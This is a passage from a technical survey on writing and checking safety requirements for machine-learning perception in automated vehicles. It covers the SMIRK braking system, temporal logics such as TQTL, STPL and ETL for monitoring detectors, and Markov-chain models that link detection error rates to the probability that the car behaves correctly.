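*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the network's. Adversarial robustness usually covers changes too small to notice, whereas this requirement also covers heavy frost or blur, as long as people's answers stay the same.

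Instead of pixel differences, Hu and colleagues use the visual change between an original x and a changed image x′, which they define as

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image; otherwise 1 − VIF(x, x′)

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original. There are two requirements, each with its own threshold:

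- Correctness-preservation: accuracy on changed images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c is at least as high as accuracy on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: on changed images with Δᵥ ≤ t_p, the network gives the same answer as on the original at least as often as it does for images with hardly any change.

The second requirement needs no labels.

To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 people on an online platform. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not car". The main experiment tested eight types of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly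 worse. For frost, t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91. On a second collection of much smaller, blurrier pictures, both thresholds for frost were 0.61, so a threshold applies only to images like those in the experiment.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some clearly failed. One network's accuracy on the small pictures fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Other results reflect the test more than the network. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points across batches of 50 images. A network passes only if its drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. With that spread, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, where its accuracy was already 99.5%. The spread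 would shrink if the network made fewer errors, but larger batches would make the test fairer.

As with adversarial robustness, a network that gives every image the same answer passes both requirements, so an engineer has to add an ordinary accuracy requirement. Both requirements also apply to averages, so good results on mild frost can offset bad results on heavy frost. Hu and colleagues define their method for object detection too, but they demonstrated it only on telling cars from other things. A pedestrian detector would need new experiments with people.

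### SMIRK: from two hazards to numbers

SMIRK is an example of a system with a full set of numerical requirements. Borg and colleagues published its code, data and safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). They limited the operational design domain to a rural road on a clear day, with the car driving at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

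A radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is below 4 seconds, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Any detection then goes through a "safety cage", which contains a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images. This network reconstructs unfamiliar things badly, so the cage rejects detections with a large reconstruction error. The cage also applies a few rules as a partial specification, for instance that pedestrians do not fly. If the cage accepts the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

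SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If it misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but Borg and colleagues rate the hazard as very severe. The other hazard is ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for something else and the driver can do nothing about it.

The table lists four requirements, the hazard behind each and the test results on the verification data. Engineers who had not developed the network ran the tests.

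| Requirement | Hazard | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies pedestrians within 80 m with at least 93% accuracy | missed pedestrian | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | missed pedestrian | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false alarms per image within 80 m | ghost braking | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| In at least 99% of runs of five images, misses a pedestrian within 80 m at most once | missed pedestrian | 99.87% | 97.7% |

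SMIRK must also locate pedestrians up to 80 m away to within 50 cm, since a wrong position could cause either hazard. The largest error was 12.8 cm. It must process at least 10 images per second, because braking late is little better than not braking. The slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the 100 milliseconds allowed.

SMIRK fails to meet at least one of the four limits in the table, with or without the cage, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements. Without the cage, the network raises too many false alarms. With the cage, 2.3% of the runs of five images contain two or more misses. The requirement allows 1%, but the evaluation applied a limit of 3%. The cage thus reduces ghost braking, but the system misses more pedestrians.

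The percentages also depend on what counts as a detection. The area shared by the reported box and the true one must be at least half of the total area they cover. If a distant child gets a badly fitting box, the test counts a false alarm, although braking would be right. The 96.1% in the first row also covers images without any pedestrian. Of the images that do show one, the network found 99.9%.

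Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in every one, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car driving at 16 m/s, and braking hardly reduced the impact speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and braking cut the speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. Both runs count as passes because SMIRK is only required to start braking. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and similar shapes.

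### What an average hides

A detector can meet limits like these and still perform poorly on a small group of people, because each limit applies to the data as a whole. Borg and colleagues therefore also report results for slices, which are subsets of images that share some feature. One slice contains the 1,031 images (about 0.5% of the total) in which the pedestrian is partly outside the picture. The network alone missed the pedestrian in 165 of these, or 16%. It also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 m in the whole data set, so these are probably the same images. Everyone counted in the overall miss rate of 0.18% would then be entering or leaving the picture, including people about to step into the road.

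The safety cage also affects people unevenly. It raised missed detections of men from 54 to 2,600, but of women only from 74 to 87, out of roughly 67,600 images each. The verification data contains only one simulated man, dressed as a construction worker, and one woman, in business clothes. Clothing is a more likely explanation than gender, because the training data included two men but nobody in work clothes. With only one figure per group, the test cannot separate the two effects.

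The usual remedy is to set limits for each slice separately. If the 7% limit on misses applied to pedestrians at the edge of the picture, SMIRK would fail, because it misses 22% of them with the cage switched on. Kuwajima and colleagues propose separate confusion matrices for the same purpose. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues divide the operational design domain into partial domains, such as sunny and rainy weather, and attach a set of requirements to each. They add partial domains until they have covered everything that affects the network. To limit the number of domains, they leave out features that should make no difference, such as air temperature, and record the omissions.

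Each slice needs enough test data of its own. Suppose a test finds no false alarms in n independent images. To conclude with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below p, n has to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For SMIRK's limit of 0.1%, this takes 2,995 images, and more if there is even one false alarm. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a public collection of driving images whose labels include three kinds of weather, two times of day and six types of place. Testing all 36 combinations would take about 108,000 images, and every further feature multiplies that number. The images also have to be independent, which successive images from one camera are not. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from only 1,888 simulated scenarios. Slices also cover only the conditions somebody has thought of. SMIRK's tests cannot measure how well it detects a person half hidden behind a parked car, because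 its simulated world has no parked cars.

### From the vehicle down to the network

The hazards explain why SMIRK has separate limits on misses and false alarms, but not the numbers. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in a published guide to safety cases for machine learning, rather than calculating it from an acceptable risk of hitting someone, and then checked by experiment that it was workable.

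ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is the car industry's document on the safety of AI components. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers first decide which parts of a system fall under ISO 26262 and which under ISO/PAS 8800, and then assign safety requirements to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the recommended starting points for more detailed requirements, which include the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, an analysis of how it could fail, and weaknesses found in operation. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for checks of data quality and coverage and for monitoring in use.

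*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already completed the hardest step, which is converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, no one has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under set conditions and ask a human to take over when necessary. The conversion requires calculating how detection errors change the car's behaviour.

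For the simpler task of detecting lane markings on a motorway, Shahbeigi and colleagues try to work from a safety target for the car down to the accuracy its network needs. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the perception system's estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 images in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. They then assume that an error in one image makes errors in the following images more likely, and calculate that the network must be correct in at least 97.3% of images.

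However, the requirement they write down is 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They justify this by citing other safeguards in the system and test results, but don't show how these lead to 0.889. Yet they use the stricter 2.7% to calculate two further limits, a recall (the share of real markings that the network finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its reports that are real) above 0.995. A last requirement limits the mean squared position error to "0.66 m", although a squared error is in square metres. A mean of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m, which is more than the perception system is allowed. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work.

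## Logics for what a perception system reports over time

Most of SMIRK's limits apply to single images. To predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds, a car also needs consistent reports over many images. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path.

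STL is poorly suited to detectors. An STL formula refers to a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance, while a detector produces a list whose length changes from frame to frame (a frame is one image of a video) as objects enter and leave the picture. The tracker, the software that matches objects between frames, may give a returning object a new identity. An engineer cannot set up a signal for each object without knowing how many there will be. STL also cannot store a value from one frame and compare it with one in a later frame, which a rule such as "the box has moved by less than 40 pixels" requires.

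### Timed Quality Temporal Logic

Adel Dokhanchi and three colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 for requirements of this kind. The same four people describe it in a patent application, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020). A formula refers to a stream of frames, and each frame is a set of entries such as (1, car, 0.9, [283, 181, 413, 231]). Each entry lists an object's number, its class, the confidence and the pixel coordinates of its bounding box.

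TQTL has its own version of the satisfaction margin, which its inventors call the quality value. The table shows the expressions that STL lacks.

| Expression | Meaning | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|
| C(x, id) = cyclist | in frame x, the detector reports object id as a cyclist | +∞ if true, −∞ if false or if the object is missing from frame x |
| P(x, id) > 0.7 | in frame x, the confidence for object id is above 0.7 | the confidence minus 0.7, or −∞ if the object is missing |
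| x. φ | φ holds, with x standing for the current frame | the margin of φ |
| ∃id@x, φ | at least one object in frame x satisfies φ | the largest margin of φ among the objects in frame x |
| ∀id@x, φ | every object in frame x satisfies φ | the smallest margin of φ among the objects in frame x |
| x ≤ y + n | frame x is at most n frames later than frame y | +∞ if true, −∞ if false |

The other operators work much as in STL. The third expression in the table, the freeze operator, stores the current frame in x so that the formula can still refer to it after "always" or "eventually" has moved on to later frames. Classes have infinite margins because there is no scale on which a pedestrian is closer to a cyclist than to a car.

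Fainekos and colleagues' main example concerns a car following a cyclist. If the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.6 in the next five frames:

always x. ∀id@x, [(C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) ⇒ always y. (x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 ⇒ (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6))]

The formula can be evaluated by hand on an invented series of five frames with one object, if the five frames in the formula are shortened to two. The margin of an implication is the larger of the margin of its second half and the negative of the margin of its first half.

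| Frame x | Report | Margin of "cyclist above 0.7" | Lowest margin of "cyclist above 0.6" in frames x to x + 2 | Margin of the implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.65 | −0.05 | −∞ | 0.05 |
| 2 | cyclist, 0.80 | 0.10 | −∞ | −0.10 |
| 3 | pedestrian, 0.70 | −∞ | −∞ | +∞ |
| 4 | cyclist, 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the last column, so the margin of the whole formula is −0.10 and the series violates the requirement. The pedestrian in frame 3 causes the violation. Frame 1 passes although the same error follows it, because a confidence of 0.65 is too low to trigger the requirement. The size of the violation depends on the detector's confidence in frame 2, where its report was right. If that confidence had been 0.69, the series would have passed with a margin of 0.01. An engineer who ranks recordings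 by this margin is therefore not ranking them by how bad the error was.

The formula also fails if the cyclist rides out of the picture within the next five frames, because a missing object has a margin of −∞. The engineer has to add an exception for that case. Hekmatnejad and colleagues include one in a similar requirement, under which a new object must get a class within one second and then keep it "until it disappears".

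### Errors in driving video

Fainekos and colleagues built a monitor for TQTL and used it to check the output of SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They ran the network on KITTI, a public collection of street recordings from Karlsruhe. In a recording made behind a cyclist, the requirement failed because the network reported a pedestrian instead of the cyclist in frames 84 and 85.

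They then weakened the formula so that, in the later frames, it was enough for the detector to report a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's position in frame x. This comparison between two frames depends on the freeze operator. The recording satisfied the weaker formula. Fainekos and colleagues consider the change appropriate if the motion-prediction software can cope with a cyclist being briefly labelled as a pedestrian. Without evidence that it can, the weaker formula only describes this detector's behaviour.

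The monitor needs each object to keep the same number from frame to frame. Fainekos and colleagues assigned these numbers by hand, but in a car a tracker has to assign them. If the tracker swaps the numbers of a cyclist and a pedestrian who pass each other, the monitor detects two changes of class even though the detector classified both people correctly. A failed formula therefore shows that there is a fault in the detector or the tracker, but not which one.

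Anand Balakrishnan, who led a follow-up study with TQTL, told USC Viterbi, his university's engineering school, that developers can use the method to find perception errors faster and then train the system further on them. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present *PerceMon*, a tool that checks such formulas while the system runs. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and to ROS, a widely used software platform for robots.

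### Adding shapes and overlap

TQTL can measure the distance between the centres of two boxes, but it has no operators for regions, so it cannot express that one box covers another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore combined it with a logic of regions to form Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). In STPL, an object's box is a set of points. A formula can take the intersection, union or complement of such sets, test whether the result is empty, and compare areas. It can also combine regions over time. For example, the union of a car's boxes over one second is the whole area the car covered at any point in that second, and their intersection is the area it covered throughout.

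One use is to check that objects do not "teleport" between frames. A simple version of such a rule requires at least 10% of each box to overlap with the same object's box in the next frame:

always ∀id₁@x. always ∀id₂. [(one frame has passed since x ∧ id₁ = id₂) ⇒ Area(box(id₁) ∩ box(id₂)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(box(id₁))]

Because id₁ carries the marker @x, box(id₁) is the box in frame x, while box(id₂) is the box in the current frame. Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and keeps its size and vertical position in the image. If it moves 60 pixels sideways, 40% of it overlaps its earlier position and the rule holds. If it moves 95 pixels, only 5% overlaps and the rule fails. A car crossing close to the camera may move that far between two frames, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues phrase their own overlap rule as a requirement on the camera: its frame rate must be high enough for every car's boxes to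 overlap between frames.

They formalised 15 requirements and illustrated them on six KITTI frames spanning 0.2 seconds. SqueezeDet reports a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. If a ban on any change of class is too strict, they suggested requiring the right class in at least four of every five frames. They also treated KITTI's own labels as detector output and found mismatches there too, so developers who use such labels as the correct answers inherit these mistakes.

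The extra expressiveness makes checking slower. No known algorithm can check every STPL formula in polynomial time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted form that can be checked in polynomial time, in which a formula that has stored a second frame may no longer refer to the first. The teleporting rule has this form, and the cyclist requirement can be rewritten to fit it because STPL can express "at most five frames after x" without storing another frame. Their algorithm checks recordings after the drive.

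### Detectors that are consistently wrong

None of these checks requires ground truth, a record of what was actually on the road. A company can therefore run them on every recording its cars bring back, without paying anyone to label the images. But a detector passes if it makes the same mistake in every frame. If it reports a cyclist as a pedestrian throughout, the condition in the cyclist requirement is never met, so the requirement holds. The requirement also holds if the detector's confidence never exceeds 0.7. A detector that never reports anything satisfies both this requirement and the height limit for pedestrians.

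A second sensor can expose some errors that a detector repeats in every frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the rule that every three-dimensional bounding box must contain at least one lidar point. A detector that reports a car in the same empty spot in every frame is consistent about the object's class but fails this rule. The rule cannot catch a pedestrian the detector never reports, because there is no box to check.

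To catch missed pedestrians, a formula has to refer to the real ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write such a requirement for a car that parks itself:

for every object y in the world: (y is a pedestrian ∧ y is within X metres) ⇒ the detector reports a pedestrian within ε of y's position

They add a tolerance over time that lets the detector fail in at most one frame out of a given number. If the number is ten, a failure is acceptable only if the previous nine frames were all correct. By their definition, any failure in the first nine frames of a recording is a violation, because there are not yet nine earlier frames to check.

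The formula is as precise as those of TQTL, but evaluating it requires knowing about every pedestrian near the car. A simulator or labelled recordings can supply this information. STPL formulas can also refer to ground truth if the data stream includes it, so the failure to detect steady errors comes from missing data, not from the logic.

### Driving networks without a list of objects

All these formulas assume that the software produces a list of objects, which an end-to-end driving network may never do. Engineers can still write STL formulas about the network's output and the resulting motion, for instance that the planned path never turns more sharply than the car can. But they can't write "if the network has detected a cyclist, it leaves 1.5 m of space", because no signal in the network represents that detection.

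Engineers could run a separate detector next to the driving network and write formulas about its reports. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that each such module adds its own errors and may work only in the conditions it was built for. Every new concept in the specification may also require adding or changing a module.

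Their alternative, Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), refers to learned representations directly. An encoder is a network that converts an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training tends to place images with similar content close together, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as a measure of similarity. An engineer who wants to express "the gripper is not holding the object" supplies a few reference pictures of an empty gripper. The encoder turns these into a target set, and the predicate (the basic condition from which formulas are built) is

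min over targets g: d(z, g) ≤ ε

Here z is the embedding of the current image, d is a distance and ε is a threshold. The predicate holds if the current image is close enough to at least one reference image. ETL combines such predicates using "not", "and", "until", "always" and "eventually".

The satisfaction margin of this predicate is the threshold minus the distance. Kapoor and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.409 and four frames with distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. "The gripper is always empty" fails because the margin is negative in the last frame, when the robot has grasped the object.

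### Setting the thresholds

The threshold determines what the predicate means, and nobody can find a suitable value just by inspecting the embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to choose it, both of which require recordings with every frame labelled with the correct answer.

The simpler one tries every distance in the recordings as a threshold and keeps the one with the best F1 score:

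F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of frames in which the predicate correctly holds, FP the number in which it wrongly holds, and FN the number in which it wrongly fails to hold. The score weights false positives and false negatives equally.

The other way is meant for cases where a miss is worse than a false alarm. For each of n recordings, it takes the largest distance among the frames in which the concept is really present, which is the hardest frame to recognise. It sorts these n values and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

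k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 40 recordings and α = 0.1, k is 37. The chance that the predicate then recognises every relevant frame of a new recording is at least 90%. This is a real guarantee, and it holds for any encoder, but it assumes that the new recording comes from the same source as the old ones. A car that has moved to another city or season does not meet that condition. The guarantee also puts no limit on false alarms.

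### How well the learned predicates work

The experiment by Kapoor and colleagues that comes closest to involving a road vehicle uses a simulated car that moves at constant speed in a plane and can turn only gradually. They generated 100 runs and compared ETL's verdicts with the car's true position. With the F1 threshold, "the car is at the goal" had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83, and the verdict matched the truth in 98.6% of frames. The match rate is a weak measure here because the precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would have been right about 95% of the time.

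For a zone the car had to avoid, precision was 0.69 and recall 0.94. Together with the agreement of 96.5%, these figures imply that false alarms made up about 3% of all frames. One false alarm is enough to violate "the car never enters the zone" for a whole run. The threshold with the guarantee raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93, as intended, but recall for the zone, where a miss matters more, fell slightly, to 0.92.

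On three simulated tasks for robot arms, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods that use embeddings. ETL's scores on the individual tasks were 0.961 for picking up and placing an object, 0.897 for stacking blocks and 0.593 for sorting them.

Kapoor and colleagues also used videos of real robots. On five multi-step tasks, ETL's average F1 score was 0.813, and it got the order of the steps right in four of them. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two.

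Kapoor and colleagues also tested the monitor on 15 real episodes in which a robot grasps an object and later lets it go. The monitor identified the order correctly in all 15, but this proves little. The predicate for "has let go" had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.162, and it matched the truth in 16.3% of frames, which is possible only if it held in practically every frame. "Grasps, then lets go" is then true as soon as the monitor recognises a grasp. They attribute the low precision to the fact that an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release.

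Street images could cause the same difficulty. Two pictures of a crossing, one with a distant pedestrian and one without, differ in only a few pixels, and an encoder may place them closer together than two pictures of the same pedestrian by day and by night. If engineers use the driving network's own embeddings, they have to set the thresholds again after retraining. If they use a separate encoder, the monitor can detect that a cyclist is in the picture, but not whether the driving network has detected the cyclist.

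### Scene graphs and the meaning of a formula

A scene graph keeps the terms readable. It has a node for each road user and lane, and labelled links such as "is in", "is ahead of" or "is within 10 m of". A monitor builds a graph for every frame and checks whether simple statements are true in it. In *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), for example, "is off road" is true exactly when the car has left the drivable roadway. Software can compile a temporal formula over such statements into an automaton, a small program that reads the statements frame by frame and outputs a verdict. The same method can monitor traffic rules. Scene flow specifications, proposed in 2025, track individual road users across successive graphs, so a rule can refer to "the car that reached the junction first".

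A simulator can supply the scene graph directly. On the road, a perception system has to build it from sensor data, and if that system misses a pedestrian, the graph has no node for them. Kapoor and colleagues' objection to extra modules also applies to scene graphs, because a separately built graph, like a separate encoder, describes the road and not what the driving network has extracted from its images. Such a graph is still enough for rules about the car's behaviour, and a person can compare it with the image to see which node or link is wrong.

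An ETL formula is harder to check in this way. In "always not near the obstacle", "near" refers to the distance between two lists of numbers computed by one particular encoder, though a reader will think of metres. A person comparing the reference pictures with the current image cannot see why the distance is 0.427 and not 0.403. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret the predicates. The word "cyclist" in a TQTL formula has a milder form of the same problem, since it means only that the detector has reported a cyclist.

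An ETL formula is still a specification in the sense that a monitor can check it exactly, but it may not express the requirement the engineer had in mind. Kapoor and colleagues define a monitor as correct if its verdict matches the true state of the world in every run, and they estimate how close it comes by counting its errors on labelled frames. An engineer who adopts ETL to avoid building a pedestrian detector therefore still needs people or a simulator to label the frames that contain pedestrians.

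## From a detector's error rates to the probability that the car behaves correctly

Labelled frames show how often a detector is wrong, but not how often its errors make the car break a rule. A probabilistic specification puts a limit on how often the car may do so. It has the form

P(the car's trace satisfies Φ) ≥ p

where Φ is an ordinary system-level requirement, such as "the car stops before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting", and p is a number such as 0.999. This form suits learned components because a car can meet it even if its detector makes occasional errors. As with a detector's error rate, the engineer has to state which conditions the probability refers to.

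Engineers can calculate the probability that the car behaves correctly if they replace the camera and the network in their model with the network's measured error rates. Nobody can calculate it from the network's parameters and all the images the network might receive. With error rates, the size of the model doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has.

### A Markov chain for five frames

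A Markov chain is a model with a set of states and a fixed probability for each step from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the states before it.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and has five frames in which to react. The detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames, and after a single detection the car brakes until it stands still. From the state "n frames left", the chain moves to "braking" with probability 0.9 and to "n − 1 frames left" with probability 0.1. If xₙ is the probability that the car brakes in time with n frames left, then

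x₀ = 0 and xₙ = 0.9 + 0.1 · xₙ₋₁

This gives 0.9 for one frame, 0.99 for two and 0.99999 for five. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do this kind of calculation for much larger chains and for temporal-logic formulas.

The probability that the car stops in time depends on the controller as well as the detector. Suppose the car releases the brake whenever the detector reports no pedestrian in a frame, and has to brake in all five frames to stop in time. With the same detector, the probability of stopping is 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

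### The pedestrian crossing

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses confusion matrices to build such chains. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, describes the method in full and applies it to a car approaching a crossing. The road consists of 1 m cells, and the car's state is its cell and speed. The crossing contains a pedestrian, an obstacle or nothing, and this does not change during the approach. At each time step the detector reports one of the three, and the controller chooses the next speed.

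The requirement is written in linear temporal logic, which resembles STL but applies to a sequence of steps and to statements that are simply true or false. If C is the last cell before the crossing, it has two parts:

- With a pedestrian on the crossing: always (the car is in C ⇒ its speed is zero), and the car never stops in an earlier cell.
- Without a pedestrian: the car never stops in C or in an earlier cell.

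A fast car that jumps over C between two time steps also satisfies the literal condition on C, so the model has to record every cell the car passes.

To get probabilities from the confusion matrix, Badithela and colleagues divide each count by the number of objects of that true class. The result M(y, x) is the probability that the detector reports y when the truth is x. The chain's transition probabilities are then

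Pr(s → s′) = the sum of M(y, x) over all reports y that make the controller take the car from s to s′

Suppose the controller slows the car down if it receives "pedestrian" and keeps its speed if it receives "obstacle" or "nothing". Each true situation has its own chain. In the chain for a real pedestrian on the crossing, the car slows down with probability M(pedestrian, pedestrian), and the probability that it keeps its speed is the sum of the probabilities of the other two reports. The controller meets the requirement whenever every report is right, so any failure in the chain comes from a detection error.

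The requirement also forbids needless stops, so an overly cautious detector can cause the car to violate it. Developers often tune detectors for high recall, accepting more false alarms in order to miss few pedestrians. In simulations with different combinations of precision and recall, Badithela and colleagues found that the highest recall did not always give the best chance of meeting the whole requirement, because the car also stopped needlessly for obstacles.

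### Which errors the matrix counts

For a test with real data, the thesis chapter uses PointPillars, a lidar detector, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. A detector's performance changes with distance, so the chapter uses a separate matrix for each 10 m interval, and the chain switches matrices as the car approaches.

A matrix by class still counts errors that make no difference to what the car does. If five people are waiting and the detector finds four, the matrix records a miss, although the planner would stop the car in either case. Badithela and colleagues therefore also use formula-based matrices, whose labels are combinations of statements such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". Two statements give four labels: neither, only a pedestrian, only an obstacle, and both. Each further statement doubles the number of labels, so ten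 statements would need test data for 1,024 labels.

A formula-based matrix can also overstate a detector's accuracy. If it covers a whole ring around the car, a detector that finds a pedestrian behind the car but misses one in front is still counted as correctly reporting "there is a pedestrian". To prevent this, Badithela and colleagues divide each ring into sections about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car, and evaluate the statements in each section. The published counts for distances up to 10 m show the effect.

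| What the matrix counts | Correct reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 1,849 of 2,907 | 63.6% |
| Rings that contain only pedestrians | 373 of 520 | 71.7% |
| Sections that contain only pedestrians | 649 of 1,004 | 64.6% |

The probability of stopping correctly for a pedestrian was also highest with whole rings, lower with sections and lowest with single pedestrians. All the results fell short of the failure rates of one in a million to one in a billion that safety-critical applications often require. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the detector using only lidar and the model having no tracker, which would keep a record of a pedestrian through a frame in which the detector missed them. They also generated 20 random matrices for each of several detection rates, and found that the probability of success was close to 1 once the detector recognised more than 99% of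 pedestrians.

### Misses that come in runs

The chain applies the same error rates at every step, whatever the detector reported in the previous frame. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat and light, so a detector that misses the person in the first frame will probably miss them in the second.

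The five-frame example shows how much this matters. Keep the average miss rate at 10%, and let c be the probability of a miss directly after another miss. The probability that all five frames fail is then

0.1 · c⁴

The probability of failure is 0.00001 if the misses are independent (c = 0.1) and 0.1 if they are fully correlated (c = 1), which is 10,000 times higher. Even a small dependence makes an estimate that assumes independence inaccurate, since raising c from 0.10 to 0.12 doubles the probability of failure.

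| Probability of a miss after a miss | Car stops if one detection is enough | Car stops if it needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.934 | 0.86 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last column shows that assuming that misses are independent isn't always optimistic. For a controller that needs a detection in every frame, runs of misses are better than scattered ones because they leave more approaches without any miss.

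The test results for SMIRK, the simulated braking system of Borg and colleagues, suggest that misses cluster. Its network missed about 0.1% of pedestrians within 80 m. If misses were independent, about 1 in 100,000 five-image runs would contain two or more, but in the tests about 130 in 100,000 did.

An engineer can build some of this dependence into the chain by adding the detector's last report to the state, which doubles or triples the number of states. The transition probabilities then have to come from pairs of successive labelled frames, because an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't record the order of errors. The extended chain is still too optimistic if a few pedestrians are hard to see throughout the car's approach. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is missed in 90% of frames, and the rest are missed in 5.8%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the detector misses the pedestrian in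 all five frames in about 3% of approaches, and nearly all of these involve the hard-to-see pedestrians.

### Recalculating when the rates change

If an engineer keeps the error rate as a symbol, the model gives a formula instead of a number. In the five-frame example, with independent misses and a miss rate of q, the probability of braking in time is 1 − q⁵. If a new test finds that q is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the engineer only has to substitute the new value, and the calculated probability of failure falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3 million. The formula stays valid after the developers retrain the detector, but they have to measure q again.

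For larger chains the exact formula can become unwieldy. Badithela and colleagues approximate it for the crossing with a straight line. For each detection rate, they sample different ways in which the errors could be divided between "obstacle" and "nothing", run the model checker on each, and find the highest line that lies below all the results. If TP is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises, and TP is at least 0.6, then

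P(the car behaves correctly with a pedestrian) ≥ 1.58 · TP − 0.622

With the 63.6% that PointPillars achieves within 10 m, this guarantees only 0.38. At 80% it would guarantee 0.64. The line also works in reverse, so a detection rate can follow from a target for the car instead of coming from a published example, as SMIRK's 93% did. In their illustration, Badithela and colleagues require a success probability of at least 0.99 · (1 − 0.1d) at a distance of d cells. This gives

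TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063 · d

which is 95.7% at one cell and 70.5% at five.

The line is least useful for good detectors. For a perfect detector, it gives a lower bound of only 0.958, although the controller never fails when every report is right. An engineer who needs a probability of 0.999 can't get it from this line at any detection rate, and has to fit a new line to detection rates above 99% or run the model checker directly. The line is also based on sampled error patterns, so the bound could be too high for a pattern the sampling missed.

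### TaxiNet: counts, a guard and confidence intervals

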